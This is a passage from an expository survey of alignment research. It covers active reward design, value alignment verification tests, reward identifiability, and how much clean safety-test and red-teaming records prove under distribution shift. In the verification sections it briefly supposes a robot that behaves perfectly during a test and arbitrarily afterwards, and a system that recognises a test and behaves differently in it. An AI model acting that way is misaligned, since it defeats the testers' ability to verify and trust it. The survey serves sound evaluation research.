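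In the flight example, Alice had chosen a $7 non-stop flight, which did not show how she felt about night flights. The system offers her two rewards, neither of which depends on stopovers. One would lead it to buy a $6 night flight, and the other an $8 daytime flight. She would not have chosen either, but her preference for the $8 flight shows that she would pay extra to avoid flying at night.

Two poor options can be hard to compare when they differ in many ways. The paper therefore also tests questions in which the system chooses one or a few weights for the designer to adjust, for example with sliders, and fixes the values of the rest.

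Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks: choosing among 100 flights described by 20 features, and moving through a grid towards "hot" objects and away from "cold" ones. The system asked 20 questions in one training environment and then acted in 100 new ones. Even randomly chosen small sets led to lower regret than plain IRD after as few as five questions. Choosing sets by information gain did substantially better than choosing them at random, and its advantage grew in later rounds, when a random question was unlikely to reduce the little uncertainty that remained.

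The designer was a program that made errors exactly as the system assumed, with the same β of 0.5, so the results show a best case. In one experiment that broke an assumption, the true reward included interactions between features, but the system considered only linear rewards. The system reached high confidence and still had high regret in new environments. Information gain measures progress in narrowing down a list of candidate rewards, and the true reward may not be on that list.

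All the questions also concern behaviour in the same training environment. If that environment has no lava, comparing proxies there cannot reveal what the developers want the system to do about lava. The paper acknowledges this and suggests designing new environments.

### Proposing environments where the reward may fail

He and Dragan took up that idea in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*. Their system needs a large pool of development environments, a way to predict the robot's behaviour in each, and the designer's current proxy. Each time the designer provides a proxy, the system updates its posterior, draws 64 environments at random from the pool, estimates the expected information gain of each, and shows her the one with the highest estimate. She then revises her reward to work in all the environments so far, or writes one for the new environment alone, as in the divide-and-conquer method.

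To simplify the estimate, the system looks only one question ahead and assumes that the designer's next proxy will equal her true reward. It also approximates its posterior with 500 sample rewards, so each proposal requires solving about 32,000 planning problems (500 rewards in 64 environments). This took four minutes on a rented cloud machine because a simple model of driving could plan for many cases at once.

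The rule does not search for failures, but the current reward tended to fail in the environments it chose. This makes sense because an environment is informative when plausible rewards disagree about what to do in it, and the current reward's behaviour can then suit only some of those rewards.

He and Dragan tested their method on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane among two other cars and two traffic cones. With a simulated designer, the method led to lower regret over nine rounds than choosing environments at random or picking the most crowded ones. Crowded scenes helped less, although they looked difficult, because the reward had usually been tuned on similar scenes already. One useful environment was a fairly empty road on which the car crashed.

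The 14 robotics experts, all from the researchers' own institution, then designed rewards for the driving they preferred, in four rounds with each method they used. Of the 36 resulting designs, those made with the information-gain rule had the fewest violations, on average, of the researchers' seven driving criteria. The experts also rated the car's behaviour in the proposed environments. In some of the scenes they marked as the clearest edge cases, the car violated none of the seven criteria, though in several it narrowly avoided a collision. A search for violations would have missed these scenes, but the experts could see that something was wrong. This is encouraging evidence that people can recognise what they want when a system shows them the right case, but with so few experts and no true reward to compare against, it doesn't tell us how reliably they do so.

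He and Dragan say that the method works best when the development pool includes every scenario that deployment can contain. If deployment is drastically different, the robot may fail in ways nobody anticipated. Their experiment hardly tested this limit, because the pool of 274,000 environments and the deployment set of 91,000 had the same kinds of objects, and the deployment set placed the other cars within a narrower range.

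A large pool can contain combinations that no designer would think to check, such as a cone and a slow car in just the wrong positions, but only combinations of things that someone put into the simulator. Alice's robot would show her a lava map only if someone had already included lava, though that person didn't need to know that it mattered to her reward.

### Which uncertainty is worth resolving

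Information gain also doesn't directly account for how bad a mistake would be. If a designer never errs, any map where her two possible aims have different best routes yields a full bit, whether the wrong route is worse by 6 or by 0.06. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) argue in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that reducing uncertainty for its own sake can waste an expert's time. For each environment, their system finds the policy with the lowest expected regret, given the probabilities it assigns to possible reward functions. The expert is then asked for a demonstration in the environment where that regret is highest.

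On Alice's map with lava across the route and even odds between her aims, crossing has an expected regret of 3 and the detour has an expected regret of 2. The map therefore scores 2, while a map with lava in the corner scores 0. If the stakes were a hundred times smaller, the score would be too. The rule still depends on the candidate rewards and the available environments, but it has the designer answer questions about the environments where, by the system's own estimate, it would otherwise do the most harm.

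### Recent systems that ask, and many that don't

Few systems published in 2025 and 2026 both invent new scenarios and ask a person what they want in them. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor to He and Dragan's method. It samples varied rewards from its posterior, computes the best trajectory for each, and finds the pair of trajectories that would be most informative to compare. An outer search changes the environment to make the comparison more informative, for example by switching a delivery robot's terrain from grass to gravel. The person then chooses the trajectory they prefer, without having to write a reward.

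Tung and colleagues report that their method learns more accurate rewards from fewer questions than earlier methods, and that users rated it higher. An earlier version of the work, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025), also found better performance in new environments, but warned that training a policy for every sampled reward can be slow. The limit on the pool still applies. In the navigation task, the reward covers only path length and four types of terrain, so no question can reveal a preference about a fifth type.

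Other recent methods ask people about behaviour without designing new environments for the questions. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from the designer's proxy reward, asks people whether they prefer the behaviour it produces or that of a reference policy, and corrects the proxy only where it gave too much reward. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) uses the designer's preferences to narrow the range of possible reward weights.

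The same rule can choose test cases for language models that write code. In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025), the model writes several programs that fit the request, runs them on possible inputs, and asks about the input whose correct output would reveal the most about which program is right. For Lahiri's request to remove duplicates, that input would be a list with repeats. If eight candidate programs are equally likely to be right, an input that splits them four against four yields one bit of information, and an input on which only one differs yields 0.54 bits.

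After four such questions, the models wrote correct programs more often than when they had made up their own questions. The advantage was smaller for the more capable models, all of which are now old. Asking for the correct output could reveal more than asking whether a proposed output was right, but it would demand more of a human user. The researchers got the answers by running a reference program rather than by asking people. A person might be unsure or might never have considered the case, and Kobalczyk and colleagues leave such answers out of their model.

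Much automated scenario generation does not involve asking developers what they meant. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a fully automated search for edge cases within the conditions an autonomous system is meant to handle. *BeSpec* (2026) runs candidate programs and uses differences in their behaviour to find and refine unclear parts of a specification. These tools can find a situation in which the right behaviour is unclear, but someone still has to decide what it should be.

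The largest example concerns the written rules that AI companies give their models. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. The researchers gave the requests to twelve models and looked for disagreement.

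They then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published rules, taking the majority verdict of three judges: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which was also one of the five. The judges found fault with all five answers for 1.1% of a random sample of requests, and for 5.1% of requests where the models disagreed strongly. Closer reading of the rules also revealed contradictions and ambiguities. Disagreement is therefore a useful sign of a gap in the rules, though models with similar training could also agree on a reading that the developers never intended. The judges agreed only moderately about what the rules required.

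Nobody asked the people who wrote the rules what they had meant. More than 70,000 of the requests produced substantial disagreement among most of the twelve models. A team that settled 100 of these a day would need almost two years, so it would have to choose which to settle first.

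## When a short test can certify behaviour in many environments

The methods described so far help a system learn what its developers want. Developers who already know what they want can instead test whether a finished system pursues the same thing. A yes-or-no answer requires less information than a full description of what the system pursues, so the test can be much shorter.

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) look for a short, fixed set of questions, like a driving test, that a person could put to any robot to establish whether it behaves well by that person's standards. They prove that such tests exist under strong assumptions, and that two queries can cover infinitely many environments. No sample of ordinary scenarios could support so broad a conclusion by itself, so their result depends on the assumptions.

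### What the robot has to get right

The value of a policy from a state is the total reward a robot can expect if it starts there and follows the policy. Later rewards count for less: a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1. Let R be the human's reward, V*(s) the highest value that any policy achieves from state s, and V(s) the value of the robot's policy, both measured by R. The robot is ε-value aligned in an environment if

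V*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε for every state s

When ε = 0, alignment is exact and the robot always does as well as possible by the human's standards. The condition covers every state, including those the robot would rarely reach, so good performance in common situations cannot make up for a disaster in a rare one.

A false pass occurs when a robot that is not ε-aligned passes the test, and a false failure occurs when an ε-aligned robot fails it. Brown and colleagues look for the smallest set of questions that keeps the probability of each error below a limit. The tester needs both limits, because a test that fails every robot would meet the limit on false passes.

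They also assume that the robot is rational, meaning that there is some reward function R′, possibly different from R, for which it takes only optimal actions in every state. This assumption lets the tester predict what the robot will do in untested situations.

### Rewards that lead to acceptable behaviour

R′ doesn't have to equal R. The central difficulty in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) is that many reward functions make the same observed policy optimal. One of them is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. A robot with that reward might behave perfectly during a test and do anything afterwards. It is therefore not enough for good behaviour to be consistent with R′.

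Brown and colleagues define a stricter one, the aligned reward set. It contains every R′ whose optimal policies are all optimal for the human too, so it doesn't matter which of them the robot follows.

To check whether a robot's reward is in this set, they assume that both rewards are weighted sums of the same known features. Take a state s, an action a that is optimal there for the human, and an action b that is not. Let Φ(s,a) be the discounted feature totals that the robot can expect if it takes a and then follows the human's optimal policy, and let Φ(s,b) be the totals if it starts with b instead. The robot's weights w′ must satisfy

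w′ · (Φ(s,a) − Φ(s,b)) > 0

for every such combination of s, a and b. Each inequality cuts the space of possible weights in two and keeps one half, so this is a half-space test, and a robot passes if its weights lie where all the kept halves overlap. Such a robot gains nothing by departing from the human's policy. Any action the human rejects is also strictly worse by the robot's own reward, so it never takes one. The zero reward fails, because zero is not greater than zero.

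Many of the inequalities usually follow from others, so the tester can remove them by linear programming and use the rest to test any robot. A robot that can report its weights needs to answer only one query. If a robot can only choose between trajectories, each choice supplies one inequality.

A robot that behaves well can still fail the test. Suppose the human is equally happy with routes A and B and dislikes C, while the robot ranks A first, C second and B last. The robot always takes A, but it fails the inequality that requires it to rank B above C.

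### Two questions about an island

Brown and colleagues illustrate the method with a small island on a grid. The human's reward is 50 for the goal, −1 for an ordinary square and −50 for water. Two preference questions are enough to verify any rational robot on this map. The first checks whether the robot would rather reach the goal than visit more ordinary squares, and the second checks whether it would rather cross ordinary squares than water.

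A simplified map shows how a question tests the weights. Suppose a safe route to the goal crosses four ordinary squares, and a shortcut crosses one ordinary square and one water square. If we ignore discounting, a robot that gives ordinary squares weight p and water weight q prefers the safe route when 4p > p + q, or 3p > q. The human's weights, p = −1 and q = −50, satisfy this because −3 > −50. A robot with p = −1 and q = −2 prefers the shortcut and fails. With q = −10 it passes, and it should, because on this map it takes the route the human wants.

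On another map, avoiding one square of water might take 15 extra ordinary squares. The human would still want the safe route, since a penalty of 15 is smaller than 50, but the robot with q = −10 would go through the water. The pass was correct for the map the tester used to derive the question, and the half-space theorem covers only that map. Brown and colleagues suggest that a tester with a known list of environments could combine the inequalities from all of them, but they leave this to future work.

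### Tests built from a person's choices

For people who can't write down their weights, Brown and colleagues use an algorithm that shows them pairs of trajectories and records which they prefer. The robot is then tested on the same pairs and has to make the same choices. The researchers remove duplicate and redundant questions from the test. They also remove any question where the two trajectories differ by less than ε in estimated value, because an acceptable robot might answer such a question differently from the person.

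This was tested in simulated driving, where a program with a hidden reward stood in for the person. The best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them used only six of the 100 preferences the program gave. Collecting more preferences improved accuracy, but the gains were small after about 50 preferences.

Each "robot" was a reward function drawn at random around the hidden one, and the researchers aimed for about half of them to be aligned. The algorithm had generated more than 1,000 questions, and a reward counted as aligned if it agreed with the hidden reward on every question where the answers differed enough in value. The perfect score therefore means that six questions predicted the result of a much longer questionnaire of the same kind. This is an impressive reduction in test length, but nobody compared the verdicts with how the cars would drive.

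In a pilot study, the researchers answered the questions themselves. The resulting test reached 72% accuracy at the best setting of ε, on rewards chosen so that guessing would be right about half the time. The researchers labelled a reward as aligned if an optimal trajectory for it seemed reasonable to them. They concede that this procedure is unjustified, since it ignores states that a reasonable policy rarely reaches. Some of the test's apparent errors may therefore be labelling errors. Because no outsiders took part, the pilot is also weak evidence of how well the method would work for the public.

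### Two queries for infinitely many environments

The second main theorem in *Value Alignment Verification* states that, for any human reward R over a set of states, a two-query test determines whether a rational agent is ε-value aligned in all environments with those states and that reward. The theorem does not assume shared features, and the environments may differ in their actions, transitions, discount factors and starting states. In each query, the tester builds an environment and sees the agent's entire optimal policy for it.

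The proof adapts a method from *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016). It rescales each reward function so that the worst state has a reward of 0 and the best has a reward of 1. On the island, the goal then has a reward of 1, an ordinary square 0.49 and water 0.

The next step shows that similar rewards lead to similar results. Suppose the two rescaled rewards differ by at most δ = ε(1 − γ)/2 in any state. Over a whole run, these differences add up to at most δ/(1 − γ), or ε/2. The robot can therefore overrate its own policy and underrate the human's best policy by at most ε/2 each, so its policy scores at most ε below the best one by the human's reward.

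We still need to check that the rewards are that close. Let r be the human's rescaled reward for a state. In both test environments, the robot can stay in its current state forever or take a gamble that sends it to the human's best state or worst state, where it stays.

- In the first environment, the chance of reaching the best state is r − δ (or 0 if that is negative). The robot must choose to stay, in every state except the best and the worst.
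- In the second, the chance is r + δ (or 1 if that is greater than 1). The robot must choose the gamble in each of those states.

With ε = 1 and γ = 0.9, δ is 0.05. On an ordinary square of the island, the robot must refuse a gamble with a 44% chance of the goal and a 56% chance of water, but accept one with a 54% chance of the goal and a 46% chance of water. If it does both, its own rescaled reward for the square lies between 0.44 and 0.54. The two choices also show that it ranks the goal above water, because a robot with the opposite ranking would prefer the first gamble and so could not rationally refuse it and accept the second.

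Amin and Singh had considered how to discover an unknown reward in this way. Their method uses binary search, so the number of environments grows with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision required. For 100 states and an error of 0.05, it needs fewer than 20 environments. Brown and colleagues need two environments for any number of states, because the tester already has a figure for each state and only has to check it from above and below.

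The proof establishes only part of the theorem. It shows that a robot that passes both queries is ε-aligned, but not that a robot that fails is misaligned. Suppose a robot's reward matches the human's except in one state, which the robot overrates by 1.5δ. The robot will refuse the second gamble there and fail, but it is still ε-aligned because its loss can never exceed 1.5δ/(1 − γ), or 0.75ε.

The value of δ also depends on the discount factor γ, which the theorem allows to vary. If γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, reward errors of 0.05 can add up to a loss of 10 instead of 1, though the total reward at stake also grows tenfold. A fixed pair of test environments therefore guarantees a loss of at most ε only when the discount factor is no higher than the tester assumed.

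The rescaling also divides by the difference between the robot's best and worst rewards, which is zero for a robot that values all states equally. Every answer is optimal for such a robot, so it might answer both queries correctly and then behave arbitrarily elsewhere. Amin and Singh point out that no number of experiments can rule out a constant reward. The tester therefore has to assume that the robot values some states more than others.

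### Why these are not two everyday scenarios

Each of the theorem's two queries requires the robot's choice in every state of an environment, whereas an ordinary test scenario shows only one sequence of actions. The number of choices therefore grows with the number of states. On a ten-by-ten grid, there are 98 relevant choices per query, or 196 for both. If a chatbot's state includes the whole conversation so far, there are too many choices for anyone to list.

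Watching the robot run reveals little of its policy. In the first environment, a robot that answers correctly stays where it started, so each run shows its choice in only one state. To see the whole policy, the tester would have to start the robot in each state or read the policy directly.

The test also requires unusual environments, in which one action from any state leads to the best or worst state with a probability the tester has set exactly. Amin and Singh think it is unrealistic for anyone to control an agent's surroundings so completely. In their experiments, the tester could only add or remove walls in a maze, which can lengthen a path but cannot move the agent from one corner to another in a single step.

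The tester must also know r for every state. Alice, who never thought of lava, could not have set the odds for a lava square. The theorem provides a short test only if someone can supply a complete statement of what the human wants.

### What varied environments reveal

When testers can use only certain environments, what they learn depends on how those environments differ. Most research on this question concerns inverse reinforcement learning, where a machine observes an expert, but the same mathematics applies when a tester observes a robot.

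Amin and Singh distinguish two reasons why behaviour leaves a reward uncertain. The first is that the same preferences can be written as different rewards, since multiplying all rewards by ten or adding the same amount to each changes no decision. The second, which can mislead a tester, is that the agent may never have faced a choice that would reveal its reward. In one of their mazes, an agent takes the shortest path to square x from wherever it starts. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from square y and pass through y when that doesn't lengthen its path. Its behaviour in a second maze shows that y matters, and in a third that it prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. A robot that passed a test in the original maze could have either reward, and its behaviour in the other two would depend on which it had.

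Their experiments suggest that using only one environment can leave large errors in estimates of value. On grids where the best square was worth 10, five others were worth 1 each and the rest were worth 0, the best method using a single maze misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that observing an agent in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, determines its reward up to a constant. The result applies to agents that choose partly at random, with better actions more likely, so that the frequencies of their choices show how strongly they prefer one action to another. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a condition for checking whether a given set of environments is enough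 to determine the reward to this degree. It also identifies cases in which data from several environments are enough to train an optimal agent for a new one, even though the reward remains ambiguous. Similarly, the robot's pass could remain valid in a new environment if every reward still consistent with its behaviour led to acceptable actions there.

Repeating a test in the same environment does not have this effect, just as more maps of grass and dirt would not have revealed whether Alice minds lava. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) therefore let the learner choose the environments in which it observes the expert. Their method first cycles through the available environments, then returns to those expected to reduce the remaining uncertainty most. In their experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations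 than the methods they compared it with.

They also prove that, across the environments available for testing, the inferred reward's worst loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds, however many environments there are. In other environments, the same rate holds except for a bias that more data cannot remove. The proof assumes that the features and the expert's degree of randomness are known, so it applies only to robots that meet those conditions.

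The kind of question a tester asks also matters. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what several kinds of data would leave undetermined even in unlimited amounts. Error-free comparisons between trajectories may reveal only how an agent ranks them. If it ranks the goal above dry land and dry land above water, we still don't know whether it would leave dry land for a gamble with even odds of the goal or the water. In environments where chance plays a part, such rankings may not determine the best policy. The gambles in the two-query test supply the missing information, because the odds an agent accepts show how far apart its rewards are.

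### Without a rational agent

All of these results assume that the agent pursues the same reward in different environments, so its behaviour in one can be used to predict its behaviour in another. If the agent pursues no consistent reward, this inference is no longer justified. A robot could choose perfectly in the two test environments because its training happened to prepare it for them, and choose badly everywhere else. A system that recognised the test and behaved differently in it would also violate the assumption.

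*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent by a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into a policy. For any reward and any policy, some planner turns that reward into that policy, because a planner may ignore the reward and always produce the same policy. A robot's correct answers are therefore compatible with every possible reward unless the tester assumes something about how the robot plans.

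Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the simplest combinations of reward and planner include degenerate ones, such as a reward of zero with a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward. They also argue that a plausible reward and its opposite can be about equally simple, given suitable planners. These arguments depend on what counts as a reasonable language for measuring simplicity, which they acknowledge is unsettled. They conclude that observation alone cannot supply the missing assumptions about reward or planning.

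This result concerns what is logically possible, and real robots may be much closer to rational than the worst case. Villin and colleagues find that their guarantees still hold if the expert is somewhat suboptimal, with an extra error proportional to how suboptimal it is. A tester could make a similar allowance for a slightly irrational robot, but would need a limit on how irrational it is in untested environments.

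### Without shared features or the same states

The half-space test can detect only differences in the weights of features that the human and the robot share. A robot on the island might also get a reward for collecting shells. If none of the trajectories in the two questions passes a shell, the robot gives the right answers but may later wade into the water to fetch one.

Brown and colleagues call shared linear features their biggest assumption. They note that the features can be complicated functions learned by a neural network, and that some robots can detect when their features fail to explain a person's behaviour and ask for new ones. They add that a test built on approximate features might still be useful. These are reasons to try the method on realistic systems, but the proof does not cover a test built on approximate features.

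The two-query test needs no features because it checks every state separately. It therefore shows nothing about states missing from its list, as lava was from the training maps in Lavaland. Skalse and colleagues make the same point about learned rewards. If the reachable states in training and deployment are very different, the learned reward in the new states depends mostly on the learning algorithm's built-in tendencies.

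A test can fail to certify behaviour in deployment even when the states are identical, if rewards depend on how the agent moves between them. Suppose that during testing an action on square A leads to B or C with equal probability. One robot gets 1 for moving from A to B and −1 for moving from A to C, and another has these rewards reversed. Both expect 0 from the action, so they behave alike. If in deployment the action always leads to B, the first robot expects 1 from it and the second expects −1. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that a reward function that fits all behaviour in one environment can give any expected value to the actions that work differently in another.

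The two-query theorem avoids this problem by assuming that rewards depend only on states, but people also care about transitions between states. A vase's owner may accept it being on the table or on the floor, but will mind if the robot gets it to the floor by knocking it over. The artificial jumps in the two test environments would reveal nothing about that.

### With only observed actions

In most tests, the tester can't read the robot's weights or its policy and sees only what it does. Brown and colleagues adapt their method to this case by choosing informative states and checking whether the robot's action in each is one the human considers optimal. They compare three ways of choosing them:

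- states where the best action is much better than the average one
- states that gave rise to the inequalities in the half-space test
- states along the trajectories that would best teach the human's reward to a learner

All of these tests can pass a misaligned robot, though none is meant to fail an exactly aligned one. On random grids with 50 sampled robots, the tests based on teaching trajectories were almost always right but occasionally passed a misaligned robot. They also needed more questions than the tests based on the inequalities. Every robot in this experiment was optimal for some reward, so its action in one state was good evidence about its actions in others.

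Without that assumption, Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observed actions can establish exact alignment, even in an environment with finitely many states and actions. The robot may choose its actions at random, so it may choose correctly every time it is tested and still choose wrongly the next time. If it steps into the water on 1% of its visits to a certain square, it will pass 100 independent checks there about 37% of the time. With 1,000 checks, the chance of a false pass falls to about 0.004%, but no finite number of checks reduces it to zero.

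## How much a clean test record proves

A clean test record puts an upper bound on how often a system is likely to fail, but it cannot prove that the system never fails. This bound is easiest to calculate when each test scenario is drawn independently from the same mix of situations that the system will meet in deployment.

### Zero failures in n trials

If a system fails with probability p on each trial, it gets through n independent trials without failing with probability (1 − p)^n. A clean record would be surprising from a system that often fails, so the tester can reject every rate at which the chance of a clean record is below 5%. The highest rate left satisfies

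(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

A clean run of 300 trials puts an upper limit of about 1% on the failure rate, and a clean run of 10,000 lowers the limit to about 0.03%. Even the second limit may be too high for a popular product. A chatbot that holds a million conversations a day and fails in 0.03% of them will fail 300 times a day.

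The 5% is the chance that a system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would produce a clean record. It is not the probability that this system's failure rate is above the limit, which also depends on what the tester knew before testing.

The rule also requires independent trials, and the trials in a test set often aren't independent. People tend to write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the others. Kaur applies a standard correction, which divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, 300 prompts are equivalent to about 88 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1% to roughly 3.4%.

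Repeated sampling raises a similar problem. According to the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, 4 of 328 test prompts drew a response worse than a fixed refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of bad responses. As Kaur points out, a reader can estimate how many prompts can draw a bad response, but not how often a user would receive one.

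### How far a clean record moves the odds

The rule of three gives a limit, but someone deciding whether to deploy may want to know how much a clean record should change their mind. Kaur compares two hypotheses, an elevated harm rate p₁ and an acceptable rate p₀, which is usually half as high. A clean record of n trials multiplies the odds of the elevated rate by

[(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]^n

A clean record on 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, multiplies the odds of an elevated failure rate of 0.1% rather than an acceptable rate of 0.05% by 0.77. Someone who began with even odds would still give the elevated rate a probability of about 44%. The factor is this close to 1 partly because the acceptable rate is half the elevated one, but replacing the acceptable rate with zero only lowers the factor to 0.59.

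A clean test record is much more informative about common harms than about rare ones. The table shows how many clean prompts it would take to reduce the odds of the elevated rate, relative to half that rate, by a given factor.

| Elevated rate | Halve the odds | Divide by 10 | Divide by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
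| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

How far the odds need to fall depends on the stakes. If deploying an unsafe system would do 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary delay, and the odds start even, the developer should wait to deploy until they have fallen by a factor of 100. If the elevated rate is 1%, a clean record on an ordinary benchmark can lower the odds that much. But if a developer can run at most 100,000 trials, a clean record cannot halve the odds when the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For harms that rare, Kaur argues, developers should rely on other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

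Kaur shows that one failure reveals more than any number of successes only when the harm is rare, though people often assume this is always true. With 520 prompts, a clean record is stronger evidence than a single failure once the elevated rate exceeds about 0.13%. At 0.2%, a clean record multiplies the odds of the elevated rate by 0.59, while a single failure multiplies them by only 1.19. At 0.01%, a clean record hardly changes the odds, and a single failure almost doubles them.

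If the higher rate is above about 0.27%, a single failure in 520 prompts favours the *lower* rate, because the tester would have expected more failures at the higher one. Kaur's most striking comparison, in which a clean record carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a failure, uses a rate of 1%, so both results suggest that the system is safer. A failure that testers can reproduce also proves that the system can cause the harm, however rarely, and that may be enough to stop a deployment if the harm must never happen.

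The same formula applies to red teaming if p₁ and p₀ are the chances that an entire campaign succeeds against an unsafe system and against an acceptable one. Suppose these chances are 90% and 10%. A failed campaign then cuts the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine. Matching that would take about 4,400 clean prompts if unsafe and acceptable systems fail on 0.1% and 0.05% of prompts. If the campaign instead succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of acceptable ones, five failed campaigns in a row are weaker evidence of safety than one failed campaign of the first kind. Both kinds succeed equally often against unsafe systems, so the strength of the evidence also depends on how often a campaign succeeds against acceptable ones.

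A campaign counts as one trial even if it contains hundreds of prompts, because the attacker adapts each prompt to the earlier responses. Developers can measure how often such campaigns succeed against unsafe systems by running them on a model known to have the dangerous capability. Laboratories often build such models, but almost none report this success rate.

Kaur's preprint comes from a company laboratory, but its mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, so anyone can check the formulas. The harm rates are less certain because Kaur has to assume them, as developers have published few estimates for leading models. The table also covers only tests of a single model. Comparing two models is harder. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% between an old model and a new one, testers would need about 3,700 prompts for each. None of the eight test sets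 that Kaur examined has that many.

### When deployment has a different mix

So far the tests and deployment have drawn from the same mix of situations. Suppose instead that a system fails on 0.01% of ordinary requests and 1% of tasks that involve tools, and that the tests contain 90% ordinary requests and 10% tool tasks. In deployment, the proportions are 40% and 60%. The overall failure rates are

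- in the tests: 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.109%
- in deployment: 0.4 × 0.01% + 0.6 × 1% = 0.604%

The rate in deployment is more than five times as high, although the system is no worse at either kind of task.

Testers who know both mixes can correct for the difference by reweighting. If Q(k) is the share of kind k in the tests and P(k) is its share in deployment, they give each test result of that kind the weight P(k)/Q(k). An ordinary request gets a weight of 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, and a tool task gets 0.6/0.1, or 6. Applying these weights to the test results gives an expected rate of 0.604%, which matches the rate in deployment.

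The weights also affect how much a clean record would prove. Ten thousand clean trials from the test mix would limit the failure rate in that mix to 0.03%. No kind of task is more than six times as common in deployment as in testing, so the limit in deployment would be 6 × 0.03%, or 0.18%. The same number of clean trials from the deployment mix would have limited the deployment failure rate to 0.03%. The limit from the test mix is looser because the testers used nine-tenths of their trials on requests that make up less than half of deployment.

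Reweighting cannot supply results for a kind of task that nobody tested. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) state in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that a similar formula requires testers to have some chance of drawing every input that could cause a failure in deployment. If the tests had contained no tool tasks, the weight for those tasks would be undefined because Q(k) would be zero. Reweighting the ordinary requests alone would add only 0.004% to the total and leave out 60% of deployment.

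The correction also gives the wrong answer when the failure rates change. Suppose the system could only read files during the tool tasks in the tests, but can also delete them in deployment. If its failure rate on tool tasks rises to 3%, its overall failure rate is 1.804%, but reweighting still gives 0.604%. Reweighting uses the correct share of each kind of task, but the tool tasks in deployment now differ from those in the tests.

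Even if the rates are stable, the categories may be too broad. Kim and colleagues tested small language models on school mathematics problems with varying names and numbers. On one problem about juggling, 82% of the errors by gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, occurred when one of the fractions was 2/7. A tester who treated all versions of this problem as one category would miss a shift towards that fraction. Finer categories would solve this, but the tester would need to know which details matter and have enough trials in each category.

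### A general bound, and what it leaves unknown

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a bound that does not require test cases of every kind. It covers systems that give yes-or-no answers, such as a filter that decides whether to block a request. For a filter f chosen from some class F of possible filters,

err_P(f) ≤ err_Q(f) + ½ d(Q, P) + λ

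Here err_Q(f) and err_P(f) are the filter's error rates in the tests and in deployment. The distance d(Q, P) measures how much the two mixes differ in ways that affect filters in the class F. Any two filters in F disagree on some fraction of test inputs and some fraction of deployment inputs, and the distance is twice the largest difference between those fractions for any pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of test and deployment error rates that any single filter in F achieves.

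The proof compares f with the filter that achieves λ. If both make few errors in the tests, they seldom disagree there. The distance limits how much more often they disagree in deployment. The other filter also makes few errors in deployment, so the number of errors f makes there cannot be much higher than the number of times the two disagree.

Before deployment, the tester can measure only err_Q(f) directly. Estimating the distance requires inputs from deployment, but not their correct answers. Traffic from an earlier model may substitute for these inputs if people will use the new model in the same way. Measuring λ also requires the correct answers, and a tester who had enough of those could measure err_P(f) directly. People who use the bound therefore usually have to assume λ is small. That assumption is wrong if the same request should get one answer in the tests and another in deployment,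 because no filter that receives only the request can then be right in both.

The bound can also be too loose to be useful. Suppose a filter made the errors in the earlier example, where tool tasks were 10% of test inputs and 60% of deployment inputs, and that F contains two filters that disagree on every tool task and nowhere else. Their rates of disagreement in testing and deployment differ by 50 percentage points, so half the distance is at least 0.5. The bound then allows an error rate of at least 50.1%, although the real rate is 0.604%. A smaller class of filters can reduce the distance, but its best filter may be worse, which raises λ.

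### What happened when whole categories were new

Researchers can measure the effect of a shift in conditions by hiding some kinds of test case and treating them as deployment. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) did this in *False Floors* for safety routers, programs that read each request and choose one of several models to answer it. Evaluators usually compare a router with the best single model. Some pick that model using the test results, which a developer choosing a model in advance would not have.

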